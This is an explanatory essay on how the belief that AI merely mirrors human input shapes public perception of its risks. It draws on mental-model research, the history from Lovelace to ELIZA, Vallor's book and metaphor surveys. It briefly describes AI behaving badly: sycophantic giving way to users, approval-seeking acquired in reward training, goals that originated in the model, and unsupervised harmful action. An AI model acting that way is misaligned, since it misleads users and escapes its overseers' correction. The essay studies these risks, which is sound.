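# How the belief that AI is a mirror shapes public perception of its risks

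## Mental models, framings and risk perception

Many people think of artificial intelligence (AI) as a mirror. They believe a chatbot reflects what humanity, its makers or its user put into it and adds nothing of its own. This belief about the source of a machine's behaviour affects where people look for danger. Those who see a mirror will look to the people who train and use the machine, while those who think the machine has aims will also want to inspect the machine itself. Psychologists studied such beliefs long before chatbots existed, mostly using simpler devices, and much of the vocabulary for these beliefs comes from that work.

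### Mental models

A mental model is a person's working idea of what a thing is and how it behaves, used to predict what it will do. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that the results can guide action. *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts Craik's example of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of geared shafts and a crank that predicts the tide although it looks nothing like the earth or the moon. A mental model can likewise be useful without resembling the thing it represents.

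A wrong mental model of a device can change how people use it. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed Michigan residents and found two theories of how a thermostat works. On the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. On the valve theory, the dial sets how much heat the furnace gives out, much as a gas pedal sets the speed of a car. Heating engineers side with the feedback theory, but Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. When these people come home to a cold house, they turn the dial far past the temperature they want in order to reach it sooner, although the furnace runs at only one speed. Princeton researchers had recorded thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey houses, and in one of them somebody moved the dial at least once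 an hour whenever anyone was awake. Kempton attributed this to the valve theory but acknowledged that a family quarrel about the temperature would produce the same pattern.

The valve theory was useful to people who held it, though. It correctly predicts that a higher setting burns more fuel, whereas one husband, reasoning from the engineers' theory, concluded that turning the heat down at night saves nothing. The valve theory was also hard to dislodge. Kempton's main informant, Bill, had heard the furnace in his parents' house switch itself on and off in the night, which a valve cannot do. He decided that some thermostats must be more sophisticated than others and kept the valve theory for the rest. Seven months later, he said he had probably gone back to his old habits. Yet he called himself "ignorant" about thermostats, so a person can hold a detailed mental model without knowing it.

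### How a metaphor carries inferences

People often understand an unfamiliar thing by modeling it on a familiar one. According to Gentner and Gentner's *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (1983), they match objects in the familiar domain (the base) to objects in the unfamiliar one (the target), then carry over the relations between the objects but not the objects' own qualities. For example, someone who compares the atom to the solar system matches the nucleus to the sun and the electrons to the planets. They infer that the electrons revolve around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow and hot. People carry over relations that belong to the same causal system more readily than isolated facts.

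Gentner and Gentner used electricity to test whether people think with such comparisons or only talk with them. Some people picture current as water in pipes and others as a crowd pushing through gates. The crowd picture makes it easy to see that two resistors side by side let through more current than one, just as two gates side by side let through more people. People who picture water tend to count two obstacles and expect less flow. The water picture should instead help with combinations of batteries, which behave like tanks stacked on top of each other or standing next to each other. Of 36 students, only 15 used one picture consistently enough to compare, but their right and wrong answers fell in the predicted pattern. A second experiment, in which 18 people learned one of the pictures from a short text, supported the prediction about resistors but not the one about batteries. This was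 partly because a comparison can draw only on what a person already knows, and many of the participants did not understand water tanks either.

Most people know that a mirror's image depends on what stands in front of the glass, that the glass may distort but does not invent, and that a mirror has no desires. If AI is a mirror, then its output depends on human input, its faults are human faults, perhaps slightly distorted, and it has no desires either. The comparison implies this last point without anyone having to argue for it. This applies Gentner and Gentner's theory to a case they did not study, and people may use the word "mirror" more loosely.

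### Four framings of AI

A framing is a description of AI that emphasizes some of its features and omits others, whereas a mental model is what a person believes about AI. One may produce the other, but whether a new description changes a belief has to be tested by experiment. Sociologists use the term "frame" in a slightly wider sense. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) defines frames as interpretive schemas that structure how groups think. The study draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals and an analysis of about 1.76 million newspaper articles and social media posts. One of the three main disputes the researchers found is about what an AI system is, with views ranging from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind".

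Researchers also choose framings deliberately. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a proposal to describe large models as cultural and social technologies, which make human writing accessible as a library does and also reorganise it on a large scale, as markets and bureaucracies do. This description directs attention to the knowledge and institutions behind an output and away from the machine's supposed mental life. That is helpful if the machine has no such life, but it could lead people to overlook something that works like one.

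Four framings matter most for how people perceive AI's risks, and each has an everyday version. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) recorded good examples in *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked a national US sample for the best metaphor for how AI works.

- In the mirror framing, AI gives back what people put into it and adds no aims of its own. "It feels like a distorted mirror," one participant wrote.
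- In the tool framing, AI is an instrument whose effects depend on who uses it and for what. A participant compared it to a car engine: "the more you put into it the more you get out of it."
- In the oracle framing, AI is a source of answers that knows more than the person asking, or judges more objectively. "AI is like a professor because it always has the answer."
- In the agent framing, AI acts in pursuit of goals and can choose how to reach them. It is "a computer deciding exactly how to research and respond to a prompt."

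Cheng and colleagues sorted the answers more finely, into 20 metaphors, and placed the last of these sentences under "computer". The categories overlap, however. The remark about the engine could easily be reworded as a remark about a mirror, since in both framings AI has no aims of its own and what it does originates with humans. In the tool framing, the user supplies the purpose, whereas in the mirror framing, the content comes from whoever is reflected, possibly all of humanity. The oracle framing concerns knowledge and leaves open whether AI has aims.

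### One harmful answer, explained four ways

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans using 24 scenarios. In one, a cook asks a fictional chatbot, Waso, for nut-free recipes because a friend with an allergy is coming to dinner. Waso might suggest a cake containing ground almonds, and the friend could end up in hospital.

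Someone with the mirror framing will trace the almonds back to people. The model repeated one of the internet's many careless recipes, or perhaps the cook's question was vague, so the remedy is better text or a better question. With the tool framing, the same event looks like an accident with a kitchen appliance. Either the cook relied on it for a job that required reading the ingredients, or the manufacturer sold a defective product. The remedies are those societies already apply to appliances, such as warnings, testing and product standards.

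Someone with the oracle framing is surprised by the cake and sees it as a gap in the knowledge of a usually reliable source, so the obvious remedy is a model that knows more. The agent framing raises the question of what the system was trying to achieve. Its training may have left it with a tendency to produce answers that please, such as an appetising cake. If that is what happened, more facts about almonds will not help much. Somebody has to change the system's aim and, until then, limit what it may do and monitor it.

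All of these explanations fit the cake, but they lead to different predictions. If the almonds came from bad recipes, removing those recipes should fix the fault. If the system pursues approval, the fault will also appear in tax advice, which removing recipes would not fix. A single harmful answer is therefore weak evidence for any one framing, and most people only ever see single answers. Li and colleagues found that participants were widely aware of failures visible in the output, such as hallucinations (fabricated statements that look like facts), but often unaware of earlier failures, such as those in how developers collect and use data. When people cannot see the cause of a failure, they can rely on a framing to explain it.

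Writers on policy have noticed the same divergence. LawAI's *AI is Like…* reviews 55 analogies used for AI and describes what each emphasises to policymakers. The tool analogy emphasises reliability and engineering, while the agent analogy emphasises responsiveness to incentives and goals. The mirror analogy may imply that algorithmic bias comes from society rather than from the technology. These are a scholar's judgements about where each analogy tends to lead an argument, not measurements of what any policymaker concluded.

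### How a language model is made

Which explanation is closest to the truth depends partly on how developers train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. Training has two stages. In the first, a neural network, which is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more probable. The resulting program can continue almost any text in the manner of the people who write such texts. In the second stage, the model produces answers or carries out tasks and is rewarded for good results. A human rater may pick the better of two answers, or a program may check whether a piece of code passes its tests. The procedure then adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour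 more likely, even if nobody specified or imagined that behaviour beforehand. Some of the people whom Cheng and colleagues asked described something like one of these stages. One wrote of "a computer predicting the next word", and another compared AI to a dog that learns tricks for rewards. The mirror framing is plausible mostly because of the first stage. It fits the second less well, because rewards reinforce any behaviour that scores well, whether or not a human being has ever done the same.

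### What risk perception measures

Risk perception is how likely and how serious people judge a harm to be, as distinct from its measured size. Likelihood and seriousness correspond to the two parts of the technical definition of risk that Li and colleagues adapt from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. Researchers usually study risk perception by asking people for their judgements. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), a standard reference in the field, describes research in which people are asked to characterise and evaluate hazardous activities and technologies.

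For the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) questioned a nationally representative sample of 2,519 adults between 7 and 16 October 2025. They report that 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. (Their detailed results label the same two answers "mostly" and "very" risky, so the summary's wording may be slightly too strong.) The figure for society barely differed by party but varied with age, with 57.4% of those aged 18 to 25 giving one of the two highest answers, against 44.1% of those over 64.

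So about twice as many people see a large risk to society as see one to themselves. These views are consistent, since a person may expect AI to harm mainly others. Someone who sees AI as a tool might also reason that careful users like themselves have little to fear. But people rate many hazards as worse for others than for themselves, whatever they believe about how the hazard works, and Eom and colleagues did not test what explains the difference here. The figures also do not show whether the respondents were right.

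The survey's questions about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, come closer to measuring framings. 41.5% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that such systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33.3% disagreed. Agreement fits the mirror framing and the tool framing equally well. Before answering, respondents had also read a description of generative AI as "a tool that can produce unique and original creations", so they had already been given one of the framings. 65.3% agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, which means that at least about 7% of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Kempton suspected that most people combine the two theories of the thermostat, and people probably combine different views of AI too.

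### From a belief to the reading of evidence

According to *Let's put a person back into Cyber-Physical-Social research*, a mental model first directs a person's attention as they gather information, then helps them interpret what they find, and then informs their decisions. For AI, this suggests a chain in which a belief about where the behaviour comes from affects trust, then blame and the choice of remedies, and finally how people interpret new evidence. Every link is a hypothesis. Few studies have tested the mirror framing itself, so much of the case rests on research into related ideas. Trust may also influence the framing, if people who already trust AI choose a flattering metaphor for that reason. Nor does belief alone determine behaviour. Bill thought that a high thermostat setting would warm the house faster, but he sometimes set the dial only to the temperature he ultimately wanted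 and put up with the cold until then, because turning it up high for quick heat felt sinful.

People's mental model of AI first affects their trust, because they must decide whether to act on an answer before they know how it will turn out. A cook who sees a chatbot as an oracle has little reason to double-check its recipe, while one who sees it as a mirror of the internet has good reason to if they distrust the internet. If the dish puts a friend in hospital, the mental model also affects whether people blame whoever wrote the online recipes, the cook, the manufacturer or the AI system itself, and therefore which remedy they favour. People who are sure that the fault lay in the online recipes will see no point in paying for a search for hidden aims in the system.

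People encounter new evidence after they have already been using the belief for some time. Suppose researchers report that a model pursued a model-originated goal, meaning an aim that no developer or user gave it. Somebody with the agent framing can accept the report as it stands. Somebody with the mirror framing can say that the model was replaying one of the many stories people have written about disobedient robots. That may be correct in a given case, but Bill's explanation for the furnace that switched itself on at night shows that people can also explain away evidence against their beliefs.

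## What people mean when they call AI a mirror

Some people who call AI a mirror mean that it reflects what humanity has written, as when somebody explains a disobedient model by pointing to old robot stories. Others mean that it reflects the company that built it, or the person typing the question. These claims differ on where a harm comes from and whether AI has aims.

### Humanity, makers or user

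Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applications, and the model ranks women below equally qualified men. If AI reflects humanity, the fault lies in the historical record. The model learned from decades of text by and about employers who preferred men, and it repeats their preference. The remedy is different data or, more ambitiously, a different society. LawAI lists "mirror to humanity" as a way of treating AI as a "culturally revealing object", something people can study to learn about the culture it came from. On this view AI has no aims of its own, but it would still reflect the many people in human writing who lie and cling to power.

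If AI reflects its makers, the harm comes from decisions at a company, such as which data to use or which answers to reward. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (Mishra and Henriksen, 2026) argues that companies give their systems names and personalities because engagement brings in data and data brings in profit. On this view, a chatbot's warmth reflects a business model, and any aims it seems to have are the company's. But "reflects its makers" can mean that a system does what its makers wanted or only that it results from what they did. When training rewards something they did not intend, only the second meaning applies.

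If AI reflects its user, then a recruiter who gets a bad result from a model is at fault, perhaps for asking it to find people like the firm's current managers. On this view, a better prompt should fix the problem, and AI has no aims beyond the request. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Fernandez (2025) cites in *Book Review*, has observed that chatbots by default often apologise and give way when a user insists that they are wrong. A tendency to give way to everybody is a stable trait of the system, and no single user put it there. It looks like a reflection of the user because the user's opinions explain what the chatbot agrees with.

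People seldom say which of these claims they mean, and they can easily switch between them. If nothing in the data explains an output, they can suggest that the makers wanted it, and if the makers did not, that the user provoked it. Some human influence lies behind everything a model does, so a belief that allows all three explanations can fit almost any behaviour. It becomes testable only when someone says whether they expect the model to reflect its data, its makers or its user.

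### From the Analytical Engine to ELIZA

The idea is older than electronic computers. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers, but she also warned that people who find they have overrated something tend to undervalue it afterwards.

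Her claim was narrower than it looks in isolation. Elsewhere in the notes, she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, and that people might use it on laws they had invented and get results they would not otherwise have thought of. The results could be new to everyone, as long as people supplied the procedure.

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark described the machines she knew of and did not rule out one that could "think for itself". He then considered two variants of her objection. The first was that machines never do anything really new, and he answered that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. The second was that machines never surprise us, and he answered that they frequently surprised him. He argued that people assume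 they see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they know it, though working these out takes effort. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to work out from its outputs how to predict the next one.

A believer in the mirror can accept all of this, since a curved mirror also surprises people. Turing's discussion of learning machines is harder to reconcile with that belief. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly by reward and punishment. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment would make it less likely to. Turing noted that these definitions do not assume that the machine has feelings. He expected that its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it, and wrote that Lovelace's view "appears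 strange in face of this."

Turing also described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and thought there were probably very many satisfactory solutions. A teacher who only approves or disapproves of results does not decide which one the machine finds. The machine's behaviour therefore depends partly on the search, even though a human set the standard. Turing had little evidence for this in 1950, because he had taught only one such machine a few things, by a method he thought too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. But rewards now play a large part in the second stage of training a language model.

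Meanwhile, people who worked with computers had found a blunter version of Lovelace's remark: "garbage in, garbage out." Between 1957 and 1964, people used the slogan to blame the programmer, the operator and the data. The earliest example in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) comes from a newspaper article of November 1957 about the US Army's computers. William Mellin, a programmer, explained that if the programmer makes mistakes, the machine will too, because "It can't think for itself." Zimmer (2005), in *GIGO (1961)*, quotes a report from July 1961 in which Vice-Admiral John Hayward used the same phrase to make a point about operators: "The system is only as good as the men who operate it." In 1964, Leonard Read, comparing the market to a computer, wrote that a computer's "answers merely reflect the data it receives."

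In a December 1961 letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, which Word Histories reproduces, W. E. Patton complained that data processing staff had coined the word "Gigo" (garbage in, garbage out) to defend their position. Patton argued that a proper system should include controls that secure the right results. The same objection applies to calling AI a mirror, because even if bad input caused an error, somebody built the system that let it through.

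ELIZA, an early chatbot, comes closest of any program to a pure mirror of its user. Weizenbaum (1966) described how key words in a typed sentence trigger rules for taking the sentence apart, and the program builds its reply from the parts. A rule written by the programmer can turn "I am unhappy" into "How long have you been unhappy?" without any information about unhappiness, because the user supplies the subject. The procedure includes nothing like Turing's search for behaviour that satisfies a teacher, so ELIZA fits Lovelace's description much better than a modern chatbot does.

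Sherry Turkle, who studied people's relationships with computers, used the word "mirror" in a different sense, for a machine that prompts people to reflect on themselves. *Computer as Rorschach* (1980) describes how people work through personal and political concerns in their relationships with computers. The title refers to the inkblot test, in which a person's reading of a shapeless blot is supposed to reveal something about the person. The best-known formulation is in *The Second Self* (1984; reissued by MIT Press in 2005), which calls the computer "a new mirror, the first psychological machine." Turkle (2004) recalled that by the mid-1980s computers were leading people to ask questions about themselves, such as where free will comes in if the mind is a program.

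Turkle's claim is about what people learn about themselves when they think about a machine, not about where the machine's output comes from. They could learn just as much from a machine with aims. *The Second Self* therefore gives little support to the belief that AI adds nothing of its own, even though it popularised the mirror metaphor.

### Vallor's argument

The fullest case for the mirror is Vallor's book *The AI Mirror* (2024), which she summarised that autumn in an interview with New Humanist. She starts with how language models work, comparing the algorithm to the mirror's surface and the data to light. The algorithm's mathematical properties determine how it turns input into output, just as the physical properties of glass determine how it reflects light. Training shines an enormous amount of human language on this surface to reproduce the patterns of the original text in new outputs.

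Next, Vallor argues that an AI system that reproduces human styles of thinking is no more a mind than a mirror that shows a body is a body. As evidence, she cites a mistake models make on a simplified version of a well-known puzzle. In the original, a traveller has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. When researchers asked models how to take just a goat across, even the latest ones suggested a series of pointless trips, copying the solution to the harder puzzle. Vallor concludes that these systems only ever mirror common patterns, even when their answers are right.

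That conclusion was too broad for the evidence. A person who hears the start of a familiar riddle may also answer the wrong question, and nobody concludes from this mistake that the person never reasons. The example is also outdated, because models have become far better at reasoning since 2024.

Vallor also rejects the way the media and the technology industry often portray AI, as a strange new mind that will soon surpass or threaten people. Vallor compares people who treat ChatGPT as a frightening new competitor to a kitten that tries to fight its own reflection. But even if AI is not a mind, it might still pursue something dangerous. A chess program has no inner life, yet it reliably works towards checkmate, and an opponent who ignores this will lose. Vallor's argument would need the further premise that only a mind can have the kind of aim that matters for safety. That premise seems doubtful,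 because Turing's definition of reward does not assume feelings.

Vallor still thinks AI can do harm. Its reflections distort, and Fernandez lists cases that critics of AI often cite, including facial recognition and COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The reflections can also captivate people, as his own reflection captivated Narcissus. Fernandez gives the example of people who use the app Replika to create AI boyfriends and girlfriends in place of human ones.

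Above all, Vallor argues that AI can reflect only the past, because all its data comes from there. She calls AI tools "mirrors pointing backwards", which become "straitjackets" on the imagination when people use them to look into the future. She draws on the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings can remake themselves. People need this ability to respond to climate change and political instability, but a society that lets AI plan its future may forget it has the ability.

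The danger therefore lies in how people use the mirror. In the New Humanist interview, Vallor says people give up power when they let AI decide who gets hired, healed or jailed, and that human institutions sometimes take this power from them. She says AI itself "is not the problem" and wants people to use it more selectively.

### What the reviewers disputed

Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, considers the argument about the past to be Vallor's most original and consequential claim. He also warns that the book lacks a detailed account of alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and that its policy proposals sometimes lack concrete detail. If Vallor's diagnosis is right, Lee writes, the proper response is sustained ethical education more than technical fixes. That conclusion depends on inferring "no threat" from "no mind". Education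 in judgement would help people who rely too much on a chatbot, but it would do little about a system that had acquired a harmful aim in training.

Fernandez sees the change of subject as a strength. People who think of AI as a computer or a brain ask whether it is aligned with human values, while people who think of it as a mirror ask whether its backward-looking reflections keep them from developing the moral skills they need. Fernandez finds the old questions interesting but thinks people need to ask others too. The shift has a drawback for risk perception, though, because asking about alignment is what would lead someone to look for a goal that originated in the model.

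Fernandez objects mainly to the comparison with Narcissus. He argues that a language model reflects much more of society than a vanity mirror, which shows one face, and that it lets users ask about the world outside their own heads. He compares this with the internet, which can trap people among like-minded views but also leads some of them to broader ones. His argument weakens the charge of narcissism more than the argument about the past, because a model can reflect society broadly and still reflect its past.

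In *Lost in the mirror*, Claire Malone objects to Vallor's hopeful suggestion that AI mirrors will be useful for communicating science. Vallor also suggests that scarce public money would be more prudently spent on research than on training armies of human communicators. Malone replies that explaining science takes human connection, and that a system without understanding could further erode public trust. Her objection uses Vallor's own premise against her, because it is unclear why anyone should rely on a mirror to explain what it does not understand.

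None of the three reviewers challenges the claim that AI is not a separate mind. They argue about what the reflections do to people, which is also the book's main concern.

### From a warning to a reassurance

The everyday belief is looser than Vallor's argument and often leads to the opposite conclusion. People may call AI "only a mirror" to suggest that there is little to worry about, whereas Vallor calls it a mirror to warn that it entrenches old injustices and weakens the habit of judgement. A reader persuaded by her whole book should worry more than before about AI in courts and hospitals, but less about an AI system with aims of its own. The book and the everyday belief agree on that last point.

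Her argument also draws on all three kinds of mirror. Humanity supplies the data, and individual users fall for their own reflections. On the makers, Fernandez quotes Vallor as saying that technologies "always embed the human values that shape our design choices." Someone who has picked up only the word "mirror" may have just one of these in mind, though one participant in Cheng and colleagues' study kept the idea of distortion, calling AI "a distorted mirror."

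The meaning of "stochastic parrot" has changed in a similar way. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. According to Pease, Ackerman and Murray-Rust, in *God, Servant, Master or Friend?*, the paper criticised language models for producing fluent language without true understanding. In popular use, the phrase became an insult, which Bender and her colleagues had not intended. It now suggests that AI is too foolish to fear, even though the paper's title refers to dangers. A model that understands nothing can still mislead people or displace workers.

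Pease and colleagues also question the assumption that prediction is trivial. Some neuroscientists think that the human brain works by constantly predicting sensory input. If so, predicting words does not show that a system is shallow, though it does not show that the system has aims either.

### Echoes, distortions and compressed copies

Other metaphors also describe AI as returning human input, but in a changed form. Roe, Furze and Perkins (2024), in *Funhouse Mirror or Echo Chamber?*, selected several for teaching students about AI. They describe an echo chamber as a system that "reflects and reinforces existing patterns". Unlike a plain mirror, an echo chamber produces output that influences the next input. They suggest a classroom exercise in which students repeatedly ask a chatbot for healthy breakfast recipes to see whether the answers become narrower. Because the harm comes from this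 feedback loop, correcting the original data might not be enough.

A funhouse mirror distorts what it reflects, so comparing AI to one allows for faults in the system as well as in the material it reflects. Roe and colleagues propose that students give several AI systems the same prompt and look for distortions that the systems share. Shared distortions might come from similar data, while differences would suggest that the makers' choices matter. A classroom test would not be enough to support either conclusion, and nobody had tried the exercises when the paper appeared. The researchers also acknowledge that the metaphor does not capture the processes that produce the distortion. It leads people to expect distorted output but does not help them predict what the distortions will be.

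The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG of the web" in 2023. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail. In this comparison, a model is a compressed copy of the internet, and its errors occur where detail was lost. The comparison describes a model's knowledge more than its motives. Pease and colleagues place Chiang's comparison on a scale that runs from an unreliable text generator to an all-knowing oracle. The idea that a model contains a copy of its data also matters in court. LawAI describes lawsuits in which plaintiffs called image generators sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their training images. Critics of this analogy answered that the models keep no such copies and behave more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement.

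Mishra and Henriksen have tabulated what such metaphors hide. In their judgement, the blurry JPEG and other descriptions of AI as a simple tool hide its capacity for surprising outputs, while the echo chamber hides the novelty of what AI generates. "Oracle" hides AI's dependence on human data, which the mirror metaphor makes obvious. They place "agent" among the humanlike metaphors, which in their view hide the absence of genuine intention. Here they take a side, since people disagree about whether AI has anything like an intention. They regard language models as, for all practical purposes, sophisticated stochastic parrots.

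### Where the comparison stops fitting

Thinking of AI as a mirror leads people to some sound expectations. They will look for old prejudices in AI output and will not take a chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation. They will also be slow to assume that a chatbot has feelings because it writes fluently.

The comparison starts to fail with training, because mirrors aren't rewarded for what they show. If a clothes shop bent its changing-room mirrors slightly at random every night and kept any bend that was followed by higher sales, after a few years the mirrors would probably flatter customers in a way nobody had designed or requested. They would still reflect whoever stood in front of them, but knowing how sales had shaped them would be more useful for predicting what a new customer would see.

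A mirror also takes no actions. A reflection does harm only when somebody looks at it and acts on what they see, which gives that person a chance to notice that something is wrong. An AI system that can send messages or run code may do harm while nobody is watching. Comparing AI to an oracle or a hand tool also leaves out this risk, because an oracle is usually pictured as waiting for a question and a tool lies still until someone picks it up. Calling AI an agent allows for unsupervised action, but it risks suggesting humanlike intentions that the system may not have.

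Defenders of the mirror comparison can rightly say that everything an AI system does comes from human beings, in the sense that people chose its rewards and gave it its permissions. But this doesn't show that the system has no aims. Parents and teachers shape a pupil's aims too, and those aims can still guide what the pupil does without them. Turing made much the same point about original work, which may grow from a seed planted by teaching.

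## How many people see AI as a mirror

When Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for a metaphor for AI, about 4% compared it to a mirror or to something else that imitates people. Many more probably hold some version of the belief, because large shares of the public choose similar statements when surveys offer them. These surveys do not ask about the belief itself, so how many people hold it is uncertain.

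### Collecting the metaphors

The researchers recruited 12,933 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They questioned about 1,000 people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and participants completed the sentence "AI is like … because …" in their own words. The researchers told them there were no wrong answers. Participants answered questions about trust in AI afterwards, so those questions could not influence their choice of metaphor. The metaphors partly predicted their answers about trust.

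Some participants may have used ChatGPT to write their answers. To filter these answers out, the researchers generated 100 answers with ChatGPT and discarded 276 responses that closely resembled one of them. They ended up with 11,790 valid metaphors.

To sort the metaphors, the researchers used a language model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A clustering program then put about 80% of the answers into 50 groups with similar embeddings, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. For example, they combined answers about stringing ideas together with answers about a chef mixing ingredients and named the group "synthesizer". They added leftover answers to the nearest group if they were similar enough, but about 1,160 remained ungrouped.

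The largest clusters were tool (10%), brain (10%), search engine (9%) and assistant (8%). The mirror cluster contained 419 answers (4%), about as many as genie (4%) and more than god (1%). Cheng and colleagues did not sort their clusters into tool, oracle and agent framings, so the matches below are an interpretation of their descriptions. The totals use the unrounded counts.

| Framing | Closest clusters | Share of valid metaphors |
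|---|---|---|
| Mirror | mirror | 4% |
| Tool | tool | 10% |
| Oracle | library, genie, teacher, god | 14% |
| Agent | assistant, robot | 15% |

Counting search engines as oracles, because they supply answers, would raise the oracle total to 22%, but a search engine is also an instrument that somebody operates. The agent total probably includes many people who do not think AI has goals of its own, since an assistant carries out someone else's wishes. One participant in the robot cluster was thinking of the machines that fill orders at Amazon.

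### What the mirror cluster contains

Cheng and colleagues describe the cluster as a mirror that "reflects, imitates, or mimics humans". But a mimic, unlike a mirror, has learned something and can perform it when the original is absent.

Some answers in the cluster fit the mirror framing well, such as one participant's statement that AI reflects "the worst of our humanity and the people that create it". Others fit less well. One participant compared AI to a cargo cult, whose members build copies of planes and runways without knowing how they work, but this comparison is mainly about AI's lack of understanding. Another chose the magic mirror from *Snow White* because it can give you answers, which is closer to the oracle framing.

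Some answers that fit the mirror framing were grouped in other clusters. One about a kid who soaks up information and "just spits it back at you" was placed under "child", and one about parroting back information was placed under "animal", next to several about training dogs. The folklore cluster includes a golem, a figure from Jewish legend that people bring to life. The participant who chose it described a being "animated by the will and desires of its creator", with no will of its own, and predicted that it would inevitably turn on that creator. So a person can start from something like the mirror framing and still expect the machine to rebel.

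In a random sample of this size, the margin of error for the mirror cluster would be only about a third of a percentage point. The 4% figure is more uncertain because of how the clustering program and the researchers sorted the answers. The share of participants who described AI as giving back what people put in could be higher or lower than 4%.

### How the researchers scored the metaphors

The researchers also wanted to know how human-like each metaphor made AI sound. They used AnthroScore, a measure based on which pronoun would best replace the word "AI" in a sentence:

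$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

To score their example sentence, "AI is a teacher", the researchers hide the word "AI" and use a language model to estimate how probable each pronoun is in the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probabilities are 0.30 for "he", 0.20 for "she" and 0.05 for "it". The ratio of "he" and "she" combined to "it" is 0.50 to 0.05, or 10, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 2.3. A score above zero counts as anthropomorphic, meaning the sentence attributes human traits to AI. For "AI is a mirror", the probabilities might be 0.02, 0.01 and 0.60. The ratio is then 0.05 and the score about −3.0, so the sentence does not count as anthropomorphic.

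The formula detects whether a sentence sounds as if it is about a person, but the writer may not believe that AI is like one. Somebody who calls AI a thief may only mean that a company copied artists' work. The mirror cluster ranked eleventh of 20 for its share of anthropomorphic answers, above the tool and search engine clusters, possibly because it includes human imitators, such as an "amateur writer" who makes approximate copies of other people's work.

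The researchers scored each metaphor for warmth and competence using published lists of words that people associate with being warm or cold, competent or incompetent. They subtracted the average embedding of the cold words from that of the warm words to get a direction from cold to warm. A metaphor's warmth is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely its embedding points in that direction, and competence is calculated the same way. Comparing AI to a wise old friend scored above zero on both, and "It grinds my gears" scored below zero on both. An answer that likened AI to a copy machine scored as competent but cold. On average, every cluster scored above zero on both qualities except "thief", which scored below zero only on warmth.

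### Fewer mirrors over time

During the study, the share of anthropomorphic metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to a teacher, friend, assistant or god became more common, and comparisons to a computer, synthesizer or search engine became rarer.

The mirror metaphor also declined, with a correlation of −0.70 between its monthly share and time, where −1 would mean a perfectly steady fall. (One table in the paper prints 0.69 without a minus sign, which looks like a slip because the text and a graph both show the mirror among the declining metaphors.) The correlation measures how consistent the decline was, not how large. The cluster averaged only about 35 answers a month, so a few more or fewer could shift its share noticeably.

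The researchers surveyed new people each month, and the mix of participants changed. White participants made up 73.8% of the sample in May 2023 and 62.8% in August 2024. Participants of colour gave more anthropomorphic metaphors on average, so part of the rise may reflect the changing sample rather than people changing their minds. The researchers describe their sample as nationally representative, but people over 64 never made up more than 2.7% of a month's participants, far below their share of American adults.

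Participants in the study aged 18 to 37 chose the mirror more often than older participants did. They also more often chose the search engine, genie, animal and child, while older participants more often chose a friend. The age difference for the mirror may be due to chance, because it was statistically significant only at the 5% level and the researchers made 60 comparisons (20 metaphors by age, gender and ethnicity). About three of those would reach that level by chance even if the groups did not differ. How often participants chose the mirror did not differ significantly by gender or ethnicity.

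### Newer metaphors and other countries

According to *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, Cheng and colleagues' study appeared in a journal in January 2026, but participants gave their answers in 2023 and 2024. The public has become more familiar with AI since then. In Pew Research Center surveys (2026), the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 40% in August 2024 to 48% in February 2026, though the question's wording changed slightly.

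In the February survey, Pew also asked which type of AI came to mind first, and 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 3% search engines. This complicates questions about "AI" in general, because someone thinking of a chatbot and someone thinking of a film robot may choose different metaphors even if they agree about both machines.

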